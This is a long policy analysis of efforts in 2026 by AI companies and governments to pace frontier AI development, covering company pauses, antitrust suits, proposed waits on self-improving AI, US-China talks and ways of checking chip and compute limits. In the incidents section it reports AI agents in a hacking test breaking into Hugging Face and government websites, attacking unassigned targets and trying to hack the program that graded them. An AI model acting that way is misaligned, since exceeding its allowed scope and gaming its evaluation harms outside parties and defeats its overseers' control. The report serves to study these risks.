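In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own level, and nobody could punish a company that ignored it.

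Anthropic had also made its own pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In an assurance game, a developer behaves this way when it expects the others to race.

A developer in that position can still offer to slow down if everyone else does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, dismisses such a pledge that Anthropic made, arguing that the company would never have to keep it because some rival would always refuse.

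### The incidents and the employees' letter

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Anthropic and other companies had similar but less severe incidents. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also hacked government websites in the United States and Australia, according to a Euronews report cited in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

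Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. That is a forecast. The incidents show only that developers can lose control of agents on a small scale.

The same month, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

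Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that it helped to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Rivals in an assurance game need this knowledge. But most of the signatories do not decide what their companies do. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

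The US government has held back two rival AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government published few rules for these restrictions, which limited access to finished models but not the development of new ones.

### The endorsements of 12 September

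Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps:

1. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, who would check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

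Leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half after Musk, and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis agreed that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

They were agreeing to something fairly loose, and nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, not halting training. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the tradeoff would be worth it. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

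The only firm commitment was to admit the embedded evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to do so whatever its rivals did, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators could let rivals see whether a company has slowed, though they don't slow it down themselves. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, cautioned that such auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they published firm terms.

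The chiefs spoke up after a summer of alarming incidents, which fits the common-enemy effect. But they had other reasons too. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, the companies were uniting partly against Congress, and they might lose interest in pacing once the pressure eased.

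President Trump at first dismissed the idea, calling talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But on 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta and Nvidia were not part of the exchange on 12 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and an auditor and a committee do not limit how fast a company works.

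### What companies stopped on their own

Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some of their own work.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Cost, in the company's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | A large part of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | No length given in its November statement | A real competitive cost, with no figure |
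| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | "Very substantial" in a close race |

OpenAI's September pause was its second. The first, in August, was a two-week halt to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release.

Anthropic's November delay is the best documented of the three. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

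The company also moved dozens of engineers into safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. More than 100 other engineers were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

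The delay is much shorter than what Amodei had hoped for in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is at most twelve months, American companies cannot gain two years by cooperating only with each other. They would need a much larger lead, or for China to slow down too.

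The newsletter Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start training and decides when its safety work is good enough. But in October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The newsletter concedes that this makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

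Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of how much investors expected the delay to cost the company.

### The models that kept coming

AI companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to begin the delayed pretraining. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

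These releases do not prove that the promises were empty. Companies release models months after they start training them, so a slowdown that began in September might not affect new products until the following year. The pace of research inside the companies is better evidence. In November METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate only compares one year with the next, so it cannot show whether Anthropic would have gone faster without its precautions. But if the work is speeding up that much, a delay of a few weeks will not return it to its earlier pace.

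### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law even if their agreement makes everyone safer. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

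Under antitrust law, an agreement to develop better models more slowly resembles an agreement to limit output. In 1969 the US government settled a case accusing carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that even under the rule of reason a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is harmful.

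Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They also cite the July letter as an earlier sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint echoes the engineers' case in arguing that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

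The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing with each other to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals who merely behave alike do not break the law. Three company heads endorsing a fourth's essay on the day it appeared is weak evidence of an agreement.

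The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to split its part of the case from the other companies' and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to allow the split, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies broke the law.

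Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Companies in an assurance game need to tell each other what they will do, and their lawyers will now see a risk in every such conversation. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

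### Should the companies get an exemption?

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain safety conversations. Supporters of some form of legal protection argue that fear of the law deters even harmless cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had earlier asked regulators to clarify what competition law allows. Another Lawfare article proposes that Congress create safe harbours, activities that the law expressly protects. It adds that the two federal competition agencies could announce, without new legislation, that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such an announcement would help companies share research, but the engineers' case suggests that it might not protect an agreement whose purpose is to reduce competition.

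Critics doubt the need for an antitrust exemption and the motives behind the request. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting on safety, which weakens the case that the companies cannot act without one.

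The critics also have reason for caution because companies that slowed down together could save a lot of money on computing power and researchers while charging customers the same. A regulator would find it hard to tell whether a joint slowdown was for safety or for profit, because it would serve both. The narrow waiver that Amodei requested is easier to defend on this point than permission to agree on a speed of development, but it would achieve less.

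If a law required every company to slow down, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying the government and not each other. On 30 November, Amodei asked for such a law.

### A compulsory wait before AI builds its successor

In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development in general. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

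The speed limit is the most specific part of Amodei's proposal. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks today's systems cannot do this but may be able to soon. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which it regards as an experiment.

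To see what a wait would do, suppose a company takes 120 days to build a model, and each model helps it build the next one in half the time. The second model would take 60 days, the third 30 and the fourth 15.

| Wait before each new model can help build the next | Days until the fourth model is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| 14 days | 267 |
| 60 days | 405 |
| 90 days | 495 |

Without a wait, the company could complete any number of further models in the first 240 days, because each takes half as long as the one before. With a 60-day wait, it could complete at most about six a year, however fast its models worked. A compulsory wait would therefore have little effect on slow progress but a large effect on an intelligence explosion. The example overstates the delay, though, because it assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait, when in practice people and older models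 would carry on.

The wait might also affect competitors unequally. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, the leader would have to wait while a company just behind it could use its newest model immediately. That would narrow the gap between the leading companies, and in some race models a closer race is more dangerous. Chinese developers would not have to wait at all unless their government agreed to a similar rule.

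To pace AI development in general, Amodei would rather set capability thresholds than cap computing power. Regulators could block the training or release of a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to an agency.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even a system that shared human values could escape control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes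 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the first limit would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing.

OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI considers this the closest thing to an IQ score for AI and has promised to publish its results.

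Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently and that it doesn't measure gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable in other ways. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, which would help if companies could agree on them.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal relies on agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role, so it would run directly into the antitrust problem.

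OpenAI's reasons for wanting common standards closely match the theory of the assurance game. Its September pause was costly, and a company that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. Eleven weeks after companies publicly agreed on pacing, one of them still described itself as slowing down alone.

### Do the warnings protect the large companies?

Some critics see these proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of doing this by spreading fear. On 12 September 2026 he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

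The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes the related argument that only companies that can afford large legal teams could comply with the rules Amodei wants, and that the officials enforcing them would hold enormous power that nobody had thought about how to control. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that Amodei has too much money at stake for anyone to take his warnings at face value. Barclay and Benard's experiments, in which players in a privileged position spent the most on exaggerating danger, show that this suspicion is reasonable in general.

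Several facts count against the suspicion that Amodei wants regulation to protect Anthropic from competitors. He made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, so he did not adopt them to protect a lead. The law he proposes would cover only frontier companies, not smaller ones. He also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, neither of which would suit a company looking for protection. However, criticism may have influenced Anthropic's position on state laws, because the company had promised in October to revise a leaked draft bill on that point. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people already distrust the industry.

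Sacks's own test gives a mixed result. Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some work without waiting for a law, and both say this was a real sacrifice. But they kept releasing models, and outsiders cannot yet measure how much either company slowed down.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, distrusts Anthropic as Sacks does, but would want stricter rules rather than fewer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that the company's attempt to lead by example also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

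Whether a law shut out small companies would depend on how legislators decided which companies it covered. Some AI bills apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that this spares them the burden, according to a third Lawfare article. If the threshold were based on capability instead, a small company that trained a single very capable model could face the same tests and waits as Google, whatever its revenue.

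## What have governments agreed on?

Governments, unlike AI companies, can make every company in a country obey the same rule and can negotiate with rival states. They might agree to share information, reduce the chance that an accident turns into a disaster, or limit how far and how fast anyone develops AI. Between 2023 and the start of December 2026, governments agreed many times to share information and a few times to guard against accidents, but they set no joint limit on development.

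### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The two main rivals therefore acknowledged a shared danger in writing. The signatories responded by promising joint research, which led to the International AI Safety Report. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with the leading companies that public bodies would test new models before release.

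Governments came closest to agreeing on a limit on AI development at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer reduced them. Any limit on development would need such thresholds. China attended but did not sign, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds.

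About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government, by contrast, objected that the text gave too little practical detail on global governance and neglected national security.

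In February 2026, more than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI altogether. The summits had gained signatures by requiring less of signatories, a trade-off that Barrett found in climate treaties.

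Governments have held separate summits on military AI. At one in A Coruña, Spain, also in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that people must remain responsible for weapons that use AI. The United States and China did not sign.

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members, but not China. The institutes share methods and run joint tests to see whether their results match, but their resources differ widely. The American institute, which has dropped "safety" from its name, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

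In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on the evidence without recommending policies, and neither body covers military AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

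The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has gone further legally, with an AI treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it in September 2024. But the treaty focuses on protecting human rights and democracy and lets governments exempt their national security work, so it leaves out much of what the AI race is about.

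### Washington and Beijing in 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The two countries cooperated more at the UN, where each co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

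In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding guards against a machine's mistake starting a nuclear war. Both sides had to give up little to agree, because the United States had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022 and leaders usually guard their power over this decision closely. The understanding restricts one use of AI and does not limit which systems either country can build.

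### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks, and China confirmed afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Terrorists would threaten both countries from outside, so they are closer to a common enemy than either country's own AI laboratories.

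The rivalry continued around the time of the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

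The dialogue took shape in September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, also took charge of the AI dialogue and held a first session, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, each government published a list of results. The lists largely match on AI. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

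The United States and China disagree about what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it "respects the US side's wording". The dispute is small, but it shows that one government's claim of agreement needs checking against the other's text.

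The incident channel would do for AI roughly what the 1963 hotline did for nuclear crises. It might keep the harmed country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it could not stop an AI system from escaping. Suppose AI agents from country A damage country B's power grid, and B thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose also that A would use the channel to claim an accident 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 30 per cent of the time after an attack. If B receives such a message, it should lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. If it hears nothing, it should raise the estimate to about 88 per cent.

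The benefit depends on attackers being reluctant to lie. If A would claim an accident 90 per cent of the time whether or not the incident was an attack, B learns nothing from the message and its estimate stays at 50 per cent. A could make a true message more convincing by handing over technical records that are hard to fake. It is unknown whether the two governments intend anything like this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By late November, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, with its scope still unclear.

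In his speech of 10 November, Bessent went further than either government's September list. He expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. The exchange would give both sides useful information without revealing how to build the models. If it happened, it would also be the first practical work on AI safety between the two governments.

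### Shenzhen

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

Xi and Trump talked for about an hour. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account includes no reply from Trump and doesn't mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

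The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's major achievements. But VOA found that no written statement after the talks included it. During the interview, his wording also shifted from people being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes to AI not acting alone in "major military actions". A rule about major actions might still allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small clash.

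| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Incident channel | In writing, September | In writing, September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Absent in September and November |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent's speech, as an aim of the dialogue | Xi's own appeal, November |
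| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview only | Absent in November |

The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower than what Bessent described, but both governments wrote it down. Reluctance to sign things doesn't explain the difference, because on the day of the Shenzhen meeting the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China and the United States could therefore agree on a text about nuclear war, but no agreed text on military AI has been published. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his account alone can't show what China thinks it promised.

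At the same gathering, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation but added that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful". On 20 November he told reporters that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He indicated that the chip restrictions would remain. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

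Bessent sees no conflict between the two aims. He told CNBC that competition had "nothing to do" with keeping people involved in major military operations, and he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kratsios made a similar distinction in September, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American position is at least coherent, since sending a message about an accident does not slow AI development. But China may be less willing to share what it knows about AI failures with a government that is trying to hold back the Chinese AI industry.

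### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, wants a broader agreement. In September he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to broker a global deal on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and set out four principles, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

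1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, in medicine and science for example, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third principles would increase information sharing, and the first would reduce accidents. None sets a limit on development, although under a strict reading of the first, a government might have to block any system that its developer could not reliably stop. Burnham warned that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world to a "tipping point", but none of his principles restricts it. The law that Amodei outlined the same day would slow it with a compulsory wait.

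The timetable is slow. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Leaders would then agree the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. By Amodei's September forecast, AI agents could take over the internet before that summit. Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul* reported, citing Reuters, that Burnham said safety measures could not wait until then.

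Britain, too, will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense if a law in Britain alone would drive developers away. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could reach one of the leading developers without other countries' consent.

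The British announcement named no other government that supported the compact. There is little reason to expect American support, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen is close to Burnham's first principle, so China might easily accept such language. However, it has accepted general language on AI before without limiting anything.

British commentators disagree about how much influence Burnham has. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Robert Booth of The Guardian compares Burnham's ambition to Harold Macmillan's role between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan's Britain had its own nuclear weapons and was a party to the 1963 test ban, but no frontier AI developer today is British-owned. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd thinks Britain could gain leverage by focusing on open models, which anyone can download, and by building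 far more data centres. For now, Britain's main asset is its institute's skill at testing models, which Burnham has offered to other countries.

### The Miami summit

The American presidency's plans for the G20 summit, which opens near Miami on 14 December, leave little room for an agreement. Patrick reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). Its three priorities are cutting regulation, securing energy supplies and promoting innovation in AI and other new technologies, according to a Greek report of 4 December (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *G20*, 2026). The United States has also broken with custom by not inviting the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

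Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time in 2026, and could use the meeting to settle how the incident channel will work. Tariffs have taken up much of their earlier meetings, and they also have to decide what happens to their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

The G20 normally acts by consensus, so the United States could block a compact in 2027. In November 2025, members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States boycotted the meeting. An AI compact reached the same way would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based.

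### What the sense of danger has produced

Rivals have cooperated where they had little to lose. They have published evidence, held talks, and promised to report accidents and keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, none of which changes who is ahead. The agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis fit the same pattern. The United States does limit China's AI development through chip controls, but it imposes them on a rival, so they are part of the competition.

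It is harder to say how much of the cooperation came from fear. The United States and China signed their frankest joint warning in 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, and the texts of 2025 and 2026 were vaguer. If a worse danger reliably brought rivals together, the agreements should have become stronger as AI improved. Changes of government explain part of the decline, since the Biden administration signed the Bletchley declaration and the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement. The United States and China announced their new dialogue in May 2026, and AI agents did not break into Hugging Face until July, so the break-in did not prompt the dialogue. Fear of a repeat may have contributed to the later incident channel, but both leaders also wanted results to announce at a summit about trade.

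Britain is the clearest case of alarm changing policy. According to the Financial Times, AI was a marginal subject for Burnham when he took office. Four months later he made it his main aim for the G20, after a warning from his own institute and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI had helped to carry out. He also said, according to IBTimes UK, that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But Britain is not among the leaders of the AI race and would give up less than the United States or China by slowing it. The countries with the most power to limit development also have the most to lose by doing so, and their sense of danger has not yet outweighed that loss.

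## Could an agreement to limit AI be checked and enforced?

A government that kept to a limit on AI development would lose ground to one that broke it in secret. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes each side want everyone to stop, but it gives neither side evidence that the other has stopped.

Verification lets each party check that the others are keeping an agreement, which raises confidence and makes cheating less attractive. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if the others catch it. Cheating benefits the state on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent. So the checks need not be perfect, but someone has to be able to impose the loss.

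### What there is to check

An agreement could cover chips, data centres, training runs and the research that AI systems do themselves. Chips are the easiest to control, because developers need thousands of specialised ones to train a leading model and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large, hot and use a lot of power. A training run leaves fewer traces outside the building, but inspectors can measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

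Research by AI systems is the hardest activity to check, because it looks like ordinary use of a finished model. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training by fitting slow cables, but AI agents could still design the next model over those cables. In August 2025 this gap seemed small, because it wasn't clear that AI systems were good enough at research for it to matter. It looks bigger now that METR has estimated that AI help explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

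In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide chip verification into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus mostly on the first task. They think the first two tasks are technically feasible because, in the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site and governments could halt chip production. Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the limits get stricter.

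### How the checks would work

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips | Smaller sites, or sites inside power-hungry factories | In use |
| Sales and factory records | Who bought chips and where new ones go | Smuggled or resold chips | Companies hold records, but no international system exists |
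| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips are there and whether they are running | What the chips are computing, and hidden sites | Routine for nuclear sites, not for AI |
| Security features built into chips | Which code and model a chip ran | Tampering by a state that owns or supplies the chips | Basic versions on sale |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that the owner did not declare | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work | Needs development |
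| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Work that does not match the owner's declaration | Data or code designed to pass the test | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Small projects with loyal staff | Available now |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially any violation | Unclear, and other countries may not trust the evidence | In use |

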